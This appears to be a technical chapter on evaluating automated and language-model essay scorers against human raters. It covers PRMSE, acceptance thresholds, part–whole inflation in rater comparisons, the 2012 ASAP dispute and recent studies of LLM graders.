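When ratings are unreliable, the estimated ceiling on a machine's agreement with them can be too uncertain to use. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* averaged workers' ratings for 237 occupations and estimated the reliability of these averages at only 0.093, which implies a ceiling of 0.30. The study's interval for the underlying correlation allows a ceiling anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.40, so a judge that correlated with these averages at 0.25 might be close to the ceiling or well below it.

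## Estimating accuracy against true scores

Testing programmes have usually judged machines by fixed thresholds for their agreement with human scores. These thresholds are simpler to apply than Uto's ceilings, but they make a machine look better or worse depending on the quality of the raters. A newer measure, the *proportional reduction in mean squared error* (PRMSE), instead estimates how accurately a machine predicts true scores.

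### The customary acceptance rules

In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for machines that work alongside human raters in high-stakes tests. All three worked at Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. Their numerical limits became customary:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | at least 0.70 |
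| Loss: human–human agreement minus machine–human agreement | below 0.10 |
| Standardised mean difference: gap between the average machine and human scores, in standard deviations | below 0.15 |

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain the rationale for the 0.70 limit in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so a machine at that limit accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores. But Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary". For their low-stakes science questions, they used an older classification that rates a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 as "good", so a machine with a kappa of 0.65 would be good by their standard but miss the 0.70 limit.

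The loss is the agreement a programme would give up by replacing a rater with the machine. For example, if two raters agree with each other at 0.80 and with the machine at 0.60, the loss is 0.20, twice the limit of 0.10. The comparison should also allow for hard-to-score tasks, on which even careful raters agree less.

The standardised mean difference detects a machine that is too harsh or too lenient overall. Such a shift does not affect correlation, and a shift of 0.15 standard deviations lowers QWK by only about 1%. But if scores follow a normal curve and the pass mark is at the average, the same shift changes the result for about 6% of students.

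The mean difference can also be small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the study by Rangel and Davalos, the language model Kimi-K2.6 was only 0.01 points too harsh on average, but it scored weak essays too high and strong essays too low.

### One machine and four groups of raters

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, used a simulation to show how much the raters affect these measures. They drew true scores for 10,000 responses from a normal distribution whose mean and spread matched those of scores on a large real test. They then simulated 200 raters in four groups of 50, which differed only in how large the raters' random errors were. They also simulated 25 scoring systems, ranging from nearly perfect ones to ones with squared errors as large as if they had given every response the average score.

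The researchers compared the scores of one good system, which correlated at 0.91 with the true scores, with ratings from pairs of raters in each group. The system's scores were the same each time, but their average correlation with the mean of two ratings was 0.69 for the least consistent raters and 0.86 for the most consistent.

The classical model predicts these figures. The expected correlation is 0.91 times the square root of the reliability of the two-rater mean:

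| Correlation between two raters | Reliability of their mean | System's expected correlation with the mean | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.69 | −0.29 |
| 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.77 | −0.22 |
| 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

The system fails the 0.70 rule with the least consistent raters and passes with the others.

The loss measure doesn't solve this problem. In the simulation it ranged from −0.30 to −0.05. It was negative because the system agreed with the raters' mean more closely than the raters agreed with each other. The system looked best when it was compared with the worst raters, because rater error lowers human–human agreement more than it lowers the machine's agreement with the mean.

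This can mislead anyone comparing systems that different researchers tested on different data. When Loukina and colleagues gave each of the 25 systems its own pair of raters, the loss measure ranked some nearly perfect systems below some mediocre ones. For example, a perfect system tested with the most consistent raters has an expected loss of 0.80 − 0.94 = −0.14. A system that correlates at 0.86 with the true scores looks better when tested with the least consistent raters, with an expected loss of 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25.

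Collecting more ratings would help, but in the simulation, stable estimates required at least ten additional ratings for every response.

### Subtracting rater error

PRMSE avoids that expense by estimating how much of the disagreement comes from the raters and subtracting it. The starting point is ordinary $R^2$, which compares the machine's squared error with the variance of the reference scores. If $M$ is the machine's score and $Y$ is the mean of $k$ ratings, then

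$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E(M-Y)^2}{\sigma_Y^2}.$$

Rater error inflates both the top and the bottom of this fraction. The mean of $k$ ratings has an error variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k$, so

$$E(M-Y)^2 = E(M-T)^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}, \qquad \sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{k}.$$

The left-hand equation requires the machine's errors to be unrelated to the raters' errors, so the developer must not have trained the machine on the ratings in the test set. Subtracting the rater error from both quantities gives

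$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{E(M-T)^2}{\sigma_T^2} = 1 - \frac{E(M-Y)^2 - \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}{\sigma_Y^2 - \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}.$$

This calculation does not require any essay's true score. Double scoring lets us estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ as half the mean squared difference between two ratings of the same essay.

Suppose the means of two ratings have a variance of 1.0, a single rating has an error variance of 0.4, and the machine's mean squared error is 0.36. Ordinary $R^2$ is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Averaging two ratings halves their error variance to 0.2, so

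$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{0.36 - 0.20}{1.0 - 0.20} = 1 - \frac{0.16}{0.80} = 0.80.$$

The machine's scores account for an estimated 80% of the variance in true scores. More than half of the machine's apparent error (0.20 out of 0.36) came from the raters.

Loukina and colleagues calculated both measures for the good system, whose $R^2$ against the true scores was 0.80. Its $R^2$ against the human scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending on the raters, while its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. PRMSE also ranked the 25 systems correctly when each had its own pair of raters.

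Rearranging the formula gives PRMSE as $R^2$ divided by the reliability of the reference score. In the example, PRMSE is 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. For machines evaluated on the same test set, the divisor is the same, so PRMSE gives the same ranking as $R^2$ and adds only an estimate of how far each machine is from perfect accuracy. The ranking by QWK may still differ, because matching the spread of human scores can raise a machine's QWK even when it increases the machine's squared error.

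### Requirements for the double-scored sample

A programme can use PRMSE without double-scoring every response. Loukina and Madnani's open-source code, *Source code for rsmtool.utils.prmse*, can combine responses that have one rating with responses that have several. It estimates the error variance from responses with at least two ratings, then weights every response by its number of ratings. The mean of two ratings has half the error variance of a single rating but twice the weight, so each response adds the same amount of rater error to the total.

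If no response has two ratings, the user must take the error variance from elsewhere, such as another test with similar raters, similar tasks and the same scale. Borrowing that test's reliability instead would be riskier, because reliability also depends on how much the essays vary.

The programme must choose the double-scored responses at random. If it rereads only difficult essays, it will probably overestimate the error in ordinary ratings and make the machine look too accurate. It must also keep the original ratings, because adjudication removes the largest disagreements and so hides some of the error. In the worked example, an evaluator who put the error variance at 0.2 instead of 0.4 would get a PRMSE of 0.71 instead of 0.80.

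Loukina and colleagues also recommend having many raters, each scoring a different set of responses, so that no one rater's habits dominate. The two sets of ratings should have similar means and variances and agree with the machine about equally well. A difference in severity between the two sets inflates the error estimate. On essays K to O in the first section, where the second rater is always one point harsher, the formula gives an error variance of 0.5 even though the raters rank the essays identically.

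The researchers recommend at least 1,000 double-scored responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. The number of these responses matters, but their share of the dataset doesn't. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE that the same system received from different pairs of raters:

| Correlation between two raters | 100 double-scored responses | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
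|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

With inconsistent raters, even 1,000 responses leave a gap of 0.24, which is larger than the difference between many competing machines.

Small samples can also produce a PRMSE above 1, which would mean the machine predicts true scores better than perfectly. This happens when the estimate of rater error is larger than the machine's squared error. Suppose the means of two ratings have a variance of 1.0, the machine's squared error is 0.22, and 0.20 of that is rater error. The correct PRMSE is 0.975. If a small sample gives an estimate of 0.25 for the rater error, subtracting it from 0.22 leaves −0.03, and PRMSE comes out at 1.04. With 100 double-scored responses and the least consistent raters, some values in the simulation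 were around 1.6.

Loukina and colleagues treat a value above 1 as a sign that the double-scored sample is too small. A large sample can also produce a value above 1 if it breaks the other conditions, for example because the machine was trained on the test ratings. A negative value means that the machine's squared error is larger than if it had given every essay the average score.

### The ETS study of thresholds

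A programme that adopts PRMSE still has to decide how high a value to require. Casabianca and colleagues studied this by making one machine's scores worse and measuring the effect on pupils' results. They used data from an English test for school pupils who might need language support. Of the 11,532 pupils, 568 had a second human rating.

The researchers altered the machine's scores for a single task, describing a picture, which raters scored from 0 to 2. The original scores were extremely accurate, with a PRMSE of 0.986. They then reduced PRMSE by changing its three components, which appear in this version of the formula:

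$$\text{PRMSE} = r^2 - \left(\frac{m_M - m_T}{\sigma_T}\right)^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_M}{\sigma_T}\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the machine's scores and the true scores, $m_M$ and $m_T$ are their means, and $s_M$ is the standard deviation of the machine's scores. PRMSE equals $r^2$ when the two means are equal and the machine's scores are compressed so that $s_M = r\sigma_T$. Any other mean or spread lowers it. The worst systems in the 2020 simulation correlated at 0.71 with the true scores but had an $R^2$ near zero, because their scores varied too widely.

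These are some results for the shortest version of the test, in which the task was worth 8.7% of the points:

| Change to the machine's scores | PRMSE | QWK | Typical difference from the human-based test score | Same performance level as with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.896 | 7.9 | 98.8% |
| Some noise | 0.788 | 0.791 | 11.9 | 97.6% |
| More noise | 0.701 | 0.737 | 14.2 | 96.7% |
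| Most noise | 0.464 | 0.565 | 16.7 | 90.0% |
| Higher average | 0.661 | 0.783 | 8.0 | 92.2% |
| Wider spread | 0.678 | 0.851 | 8.2 | 98.7% |

The largest difference was nearly a quarter of the test scores' standard deviation, which was about 70. Noise distorted test scores much more than a change in average or spread that lowered PRMSE by a similar amount. One likely reason is that the researchers re-estimated the task's difficulty and other statistical properties after each change, which could compensate for a shift or a wider spread. Scoring that simply adds up points would not include this adjustment.

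Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a minimum unless other evidence supports the machine's scores, such as correlations with an outside measure of the same ability. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider the consequences for the student and how much the machine's scores contribute to the total. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) also treats values above 0.95 and below 0.70 separately, and it warns that a single threshold generally won't suit every test.

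A PRMSE of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.70 with single ratings are different standards. If a machine correlates at 0.70 with single ratings, its squared correlation with the true scores is 0.49 divided by the reliability of a single rating. For the picture task, where raters correlated at 0.82, the PRMSE would be at most 0.60. The two standards match only when a single rating has a reliability of 0.70 and the machine's scores have the average and spread that minimize error against the true scores.

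The evidence for the suggested minimum comes from one task on one test, and replacing a single score rarely changes a total much. If a machine scored several tasks, each might need a higher PRMSE to keep the effect on the total small.

Casabianca and colleagues also mention a task with a PRMSE of 0.25, although its QWK was 0.86 and its mean difference was 0.01. Under the classical model, these values can't all come from the same set of scores, because a QWK of 0.86 with almost equal averages implies an $R^2$ of at least 0.43, and PRMSE can't be lower than a positive $R^2$. The PRMSE and QWK were probably calculated from different samples, or from rounded and unrounded versions of the scores.

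### PRMSE with language-model scorers

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, used PRMSE to test four language models on answers from Massachusetts state tests. They gave each model the question, the official rubric and example answers at different score levels, without training it on scored responses. The English answers had separate scores for reading comprehension and for written expression:

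| Model | Responses | Reading: QWK | Reading: PRMSE | Writing: QWK | Writing: PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 | 0.890 | 0.941 | 0.755 | 0.668 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 125 | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.778 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5 | 128 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.495 | 0.231 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 110 | 0.564 | 0.295 | 0.393 | 0.201 |

On writing, both Claude models met the usual 0.70 threshold for QWK but fell just short of 0.70 on PRMSE. The models did better on mathematics, where GPT-5 had a QWK of 0.951 and a PRMSE of 0.946.

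These PRMSE figures are much less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Tian and colleagues note that the measure requires more than one human score, but they describe each response as having a single official score and don't report how many had a second rating. Even if all of them did, about 120 responses would be far fewer than the recommended 1,000.

The published squared errors for reading imply that the researchers subtracted a rater-error variance of roughly 0.4, which raised Claude Sonnet 4 from an $R^2$ of about 0.80 to a PRMSE of 0.94. If the actual error variance was half as large, the model's PRMSE would be about 0.87.

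The models also didn't all score the same responses, because some attempts timed out or produced unusable output. PRMSE corrects for rater error, but it can't correct for missing scores if a model failed on the hardest responses.

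## Comparing a machine with one human rater

PRMSE shows how far a machine is from perfect accuracy, but programmes and newspapers usually want to know whether it scores essays as well as a person. To answer that, an evaluator needs a human figure to compare with the machine's agreement with the reference score. When the reference score comes from two ratings, one rater's agreement with it is too high for a fair comparison, because that rater helped to produce the score. The two raters' agreement with each other is usually too low, because each rating contains more error than the reference score does.

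### How a rater's own score inflates agreement

Suppose the reference score is the mean of two ratings, each with a variance of 1 and a reliability of $\rho$. The mean then has a variance of $(1+\rho)/2$. Its covariance with either rating is also $(1+\rho)/2$, because half of the mean is that same rating. The correlation between a rater and the mean is therefore

$$r_{\text{own}} = \frac{(1+\rho)/2}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

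A rater who did not contribute to the reference score has an expected correlation with it of $\rho\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$, which is the human-like ceiling from an earlier section.

| Reliability of one rating | Two raters with each other | New rater with the mean | Original rater with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

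In the top row, both raters give scores at random. Each rater's scores still correlate at 0.71 with the average of the two, which meets the customary threshold of 0.70.

Larger panels reduce this *part–whole inflation*. With a reliability of 0.50, an original rater's correlation with the panel mean is 0.29 higher than a new rater's in a panel of two, but only 0.07 higher in a panel of ten.

Using the agreement between two raters as the human benchmark can instead make the machine look better than it is, because a machine can beat that benchmark and still be less accurate than either rater, as explained earlier. Comparing the machine with only one rater avoids this. For example, if a machine's scores correlate at 0.80 with the true scores and each rater's correlate at 0.85, the machine's expected correlation with one rater is 0.68, below the raters' expected correlation of 0.72 with each other.

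### The 2012 ASAP dispute

This choice of human figure was central to a dispute over the ASAP competition. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner tested nine scoring engines, mostly from testing companies, on 4,343 essays. They concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. The University of Akron, where Shermis was a dean, announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release.

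On set 5, which asked about the mood of a memoir, the two raters had a QWK of 0.74 with each other. The median engine had a QWK of 0.81 with the final score, and the first rater had 0.89 with it. The engine therefore looks better than a human rater if its QWK is compared with the 0.74 between raters, but worse if it is compared with the first rater's 0.89.

Shermis and Hamner compared the engines with the 0.74 agreement between the two raters. There is good reason to avoid the 0.89 agreement between the first rater and the final score, since the first rater's score helped determine the final one. Perelman accepts that this may explain why individual raters agreed so closely with the final scores, but objects that the study still measured people and machines in different ways. Perelman says the usual method is to compare the machine with each rater separately, then compare those results with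 the raters' agreement with each other.

Perelman's other main objection concerns sets 3 to 6, where the final score was the higher of the two ratings. Perelman imagines two people applying for a job as an essay reader. The company judges one by how well their scores agree with an existing reader's. It tells the other in advance that it will use the higher of two readers' scores. This applicant therefore picks the higher score whenever in doubt, and gets the job.

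The size of this advantage is easy to work out for an essay exactly on the border between a 3 and a 4, where each rater is equally likely to give either score:

| Comparison | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 50% |
| New rater with the higher rating | 50% |
| Original rater with the higher rating | 75% |
| Machine that always gives a 4, with the higher rating | 75% |

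The published averages suggest that the engines had learned to score higher than the human raters. On set 5, the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

The higher-rating rule has less effect on QWK than on exact agreement. If scores on set 5 have a standard deviation of about one point, the 0.18-point difference between the raters' average score and the average final score would lower a new rater's QWK by less than 0.02.

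Set 2 allows a fair comparison without any correction, because the first rater's score was the final score and the second rater had no part in it. The second rater agreed with the final score more closely than any engine did, with a QWK of 0.80 on the first trait and 0.76 on the second. No engine exceeded 0.74 on either trait. Perelman considers this the study's only direct comparison of people and machines.

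For the other sets, we can estimate how well a new rater would have done. This table uses correlations, and its last column applies the formula above to the sums and the earlier normal-curve approximation to the higher-rating rule:

| Set | Two raters with each other | Median engine with final score | New rater with final score (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2, first trait | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
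| 2, second trait | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The median engine was about as accurate as one rater on sets 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and clearly less accurate on sets 2, 3 and 4. Shermis and Hamner's baseline puts the same side ahead on each set but overstates the engines' advantage. On set 1, for example, the median engine's advantage is 0.07 with their baseline but 0.02 here, which is within the margin of error for a test set of about 600 essays.

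Some of Perelman's own comparisons favour the raters. Perelman points out that on six of the nine sets of scores, the two raters agreed exactly with each other more often than the best engine agreed exactly with the final score. In three of those six (sets 1, 7 and 8), the final score is a sum. On set 1, the raters had to match each other on a six-level scale, while the engines had to match a total with eleven levels.

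Perelman also notes that nine engines, nine sets of scores and five measures give 405 results, some of which will be high by chance. Shermis and Hamner reported no significance tests, and Shermis later told a reporter that major vendors had made omitting them a condition of the study. Perelman called on Shermis and Hamner to consider retracting the study. He thought the data gave some but not conclusive support to the view that the human raters were more reliable than the engines.

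### Fairer comparisons

An evaluator can compare a human rater and a machine fairly by measuring how well each agrees with the same reference score, calculated without that rater's own rating. Alternatively, the evaluator can replace one rater with the machine and measure how the group's agreement changes.

| Design | The machine passes if | What "human-level" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Same rater | it agrees with each rater as well as the other rater does | about as accurate as one rater |
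| Held-out rater | it agrees with the remaining raters' average or median as well as the held-out rater does | about as accurate as a typical member of the panel |
| Replacement | the group's agreement doesn't fall when it replaces a rater | fits in with the group at least as well as the person it replaced |

The held-out design needs at least three ratings per essay to be a separate test. With two, it is the same as comparing the machine and one rater with the other rater. The evaluator should hold out each rater in turn so that one unusually good or bad rater doesn't decide the result. "Accurate" here means close to the raters' consensus, whether or not the consensus is right.

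### A French test with up to 55 raters

The choice of reference score can reverse the result even when the machines are the same. Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, trained eight types of system on essays from a French proficiency test. All were based on CamemBERT, a French language model that researchers train on scored essays, whereas a chatbot scores from instructions. The essays are scored on a six-level scale from A1, for beginners, to C2.

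The main collection has 27,683 essays, mostly with two ratings each. A second collection has 961 essays, each with between 9 and 55 ratings. The table gives QWK with the reference score for individual raters and for four of the systems:

| | Two-rater reference | Reference from 9 to 55 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters | 0.91 | 0.88 and 0.89 |
| Four systems | 0.88–0.89 | 0.91–0.92 |

The raters' lead in the main collection is what we would expect from part–whole inflation. The two raters had a QWK of 0.83 with each other. The reference score was normally one of their two ratings, so each rater's squared disagreement with it should be about half that with the other rater. Each rater's QWK with the reference score should therefore be about 1 − 0.17/2, or 0.915, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

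In the second collection, the researchers picked two raters at random from the larger pool for each essay and compared their ratings with the reference score. This is close to a held-out test, because each rater's own rating makes up at most about a tenth of the reference score. Under the classical model, including that rating would raise the rater's correlation with the score by about 0.02 at most, so removing it would slightly increase the systems' lead.

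The best system gave exactly the right level to 67% of these essays, compared with 59% and 65% for the raters. It was within one level on 99%, compared with 96% for the raters. On this evidence, the system was closer to a large panel's judgement than a typical single rater was. This is a stronger result than exceeding the agreement between two raters.

Wilkens and colleagues still decline to call the systems superhuman. They say so when discussing a related result, that the systems' confidence matched their accuracy better than the raters' did. They also found mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. The best system appeared to rely heavily on spelling errors and rated some badly spelled essays A1 that people had rated B1. In another essay, the writer repeatedly typed "è" for "e", which misled the system, though a native speaker could easily read past it. The systems also can't detect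 off-topic answers. The organisation that runs the test uses automated scoring alongside human raters.

### Essays on which raters disagree

Machines often appear most accurate, compared with a single rater, on essays that raters disagree about. In the main French collection, 791 essays had ratings two levels apart. On these essays, individual raters had a QWK of 0.66 with the reference score, and the four systems had 0.81 or 0.82.

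Much of that lead comes from how the researchers selected the essays. If one rater gives an essay A2 and the other gives it B2, and one of those becomes the reference level, each rater is either exactly right or two levels off. A system that chooses B1 is always one level off. The raters were exactly right more often, on 45% of these essays compared with 35–37% for the systems, but their mean squared error was 1.88, about twice the systems' 0.84 to 0.91.

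He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, designed a test that checks for this problem. They studied language models that judge software work instead of essays. In one dataset, six people had rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to their code, from 0 to 4 for how well they explained the reason for the change. The researchers grouped the messages by the range of the six ratings and compared the language model GPT-4 with held-out raters. The figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha:

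| Range of the six ratings | Share of messages | Raters with each other | Held-out rater with the others' median | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Over all the messages, GPT-4 appears to beat people when compared with the 0.69, but not with the 0.78. On the most disputed messages, its lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. When the researchers used three raters to select the disputed messages and the other three to test GPT-4, the lead was only 0.03.

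Nine students rated 124 code samples for readability, and their agreement with each other was 0.23. The language model Mistral Large scored 0.28, but held-out raters averaged 0.40. The formula for the human-like ceiling also gives 0.40 for a rater with a reliability of 0.23 compared with a reference score from eight others.

Comparing a machine with a held-out rater doesn't solve the selection problem if that rater's scores help determine which items count as disputed. On summaries of computer code that had three different ratings, GPT-4-turbo beat held-out raters by 0.43. He et al. then put a person in the machine's place and used only the other two raters to select the disputed summaries. That person also appeared to beat the raters, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller than the person's, at 0.26 and 0.30.

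Selecting items on which all the raters agree has the opposite effect, because it guarantees each rater perfect agreement with the others. When the researchers selected items using only the other raters' scores, the held-out rater's agreement on the unanimous commit messages fell from 1.00 to 0.76. GPT-4 still did significantly worse.

Newer models still scored lower than held-out raters on the commit messages, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scoring between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the raters. We can't infer from these results how well the same models would score essays, but the held-out and selection tests would work equally well on an essay dataset with enough ratings.

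### Replacing a rater

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used the replacement design on 631 answers that university students wrote in German for tasks in economics and medicine. Two to five people had rated each answer on a list of criteria, most of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the student named a particular diagnosis. The researchers tried 15 language models with various prompts, replaced each rater in turn with each model, and recalculated the group's agreement.

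For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and prompt could replace at least one rater without lowering agreement. At least one combination also passed the *Alternative Annotator Test* for 90 criteria. This test compares the model and each rater with the rest of the group, and the model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the raters. The test also includes an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person.

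But only 14.6% of the 20,464 replacements that the researchers tested left agreement unchanged or higher. They tested about 200 replacements for each criterion, and at that success rate even 20 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. (The real attempts were not independent, since many used the same model or prompt.) To find out whether the best combination did well only by chance, a programme would have to choose it using some of the answers and test it on others.

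The result also depends on which rater the machine replaces. Suppose raters A and B correlate at 0.80 with each other, and each correlates at 0.30 with rater C. The average correlation is 0.47. If a machine that correlates at 0.50 with A and B replaces C, the average rises to 0.60, although the machine is much less consistent with A and B than they are with each other. If it instead replaces A and correlates at 0.30 with C, the average falls from 0.47 to 0.37.

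Baumartz and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can rise because a model replaced the only rater who was right, or fall because the model is more accurate than the people. They also found that models matched human agreement more easily when it was low. For one economics task, the raters' alpha was only 0.035 on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, so a model could maintain the group's agreement there without being very useful.

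Replacing two raters with models preserved agreement on 93 criteria, four more than replacing one did in the same experiments. Language models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so adding a second model can raise the group's agreement even if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that two models are safer than one. The researchers conclude that people still need to check the models for each task and criterion.

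### Language models as essay scorers

The broadest summary of language-model essay scoring doesn't support a general claim of human-level performance. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, posted in December 2025, covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 across the 38 studies for which the paper recorded it, and many values were below 0.70. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

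The synthesis gives no overall average because the studies were too different and some reported only their best result, while others reported an average or a full range. Most of the evidence comes from older models. GPT-4 appeared in 32 studies and GPT-3.5 in 22, compared with five for Claude and three for Gemini.

A QWK on its own can't show whether a model matches a human rater. A QWK of 0.60 is higher than the agreement between two raters on ELLIPSE but much lower than the agreement on most ASAP sets. Each study would need a fair human QWK on the same essays for comparison.

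Sunkavalli compares language models and one trained rater with the other rater, who serves as the reference, on sets 1, 2, 7 and 8 of ASAP. Across the four sets, the best model's correlation with the reference rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, and the other human rater's ranged from 0.62 to 0.77. On set 8, which consists of long stories, the best model had a higher correlation than the human rater (0.69 compared with 0.62). The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, had no training on scored ASAP essays.

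A model that matches a rater's correlation may still be unfit to replace that rater, because correlation does not measure how harshly each one scores. On each set, the two human raters' average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%. To show the effect on students, Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on set 1 and treated the second rater's decisions as correct. By that standard, the first rater wrongly failed 4% of all the essays and the median model wrongly failed 66%.

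Adjusting a model's scores to match a sample of human-scored essays can remove much of this harshness. On the Portuguese essays described earlier, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before adjustment and 10% after. But the adjusted model wrongly passed 16%, so it still made the wrong decision on about a quarter of them.

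## Why human consensus can differ from writing quality

The comparisons so far take the raters' consensus as the standard, but raters can agree with each other and still misjudge the writing. In the classical model, a preference that they all share, such as extra credit for length, is part of the true score. To treat it as an error, we can split the true score in two:

$$X_{ij} = Q_i + S_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

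Here $Q_i$ is the quality of essay $i$, $S_i$ is the *shared error*, the amount by which raters as a group overrate or underrate the essay, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s individual error. The true score is $Q_i + S_i$.

Suppose these three parts are independent and have variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any two raters have the quality and the shared error in common, so their ratings correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. Averaging removes only the individual error, so the mean of an unlimited number of ratings correlates with quality at

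$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}} = 0.79.$$

| Raters | Reliability of their mean | Correlation of their mean with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The size of the shared error cannot be estimated from the ratings alone. Two raters would also correlate at 0.80 if quality had a variance of 0.8 and shared error had none, or if quality had a variance of 0.1 and shared error 0.7. The average score of an unlimited panel would correlate with quality at 1.00 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

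### Machines that learn shared error

A machine can raise its agreement with raters by learning their shared error. Suppose a machine captures half the variance in quality and nothing else. Its developer then adds features that predict the shared error exactly. The first two rows of this table show the effect, and the other two show machines that capture all the variance in quality. The reference score is the mean of two ratings.

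| What the machine predicts | Correlation with reference score | PRMSE | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of quality | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Half of quality and all the shared error | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| All of quality | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| All of quality and all the shared error | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The added features make the first machine look much better, even better than the machine that measures quality perfectly, although it now measures quality much worse. PRMSE also ranks these two machines in the wrong order, because it treats everything that raters have in common as true score. A programme that required a PRMSE of 0.70 would reject the machine that measures quality perfectly.

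The machine can learn an error that raters share only if something in its input predicts that error. If neat handwriting sways the raters but the machine is given typed copies, handwriting only adds noise to the scores the machine learns from. Length, however, is easy to count from the text. Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* describes how e-rater, ETS's scoring engine, measured organisation by the number of parts in an essay, such as a thesis and main points, and development by the average number of words in each part. Multiplying the two gives roughly the essay's length. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers found both features so closely related to word count that they could use length instead.

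### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

The best-known study of what readers value in student writing is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). In it, 53 distinguished readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers didn't try to make them agree, because they wanted to see how educated people differ when nobody controls their grading.

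The readers could give nine different grades. Every paper received at least five of them, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

The number of different grades a paper received exaggerates the disagreement, because it rises with the number of readers. If grades follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of two points, 53 readers whose grades correlate at 0.31 would give an average paper about eight different grades. They would still give it about six if the correlation were 0.70. The correlation is a better measure of these readers' disagreement, and 0.31 is far below the roughly 0.75 typical of trained raters on the ASAP essays.

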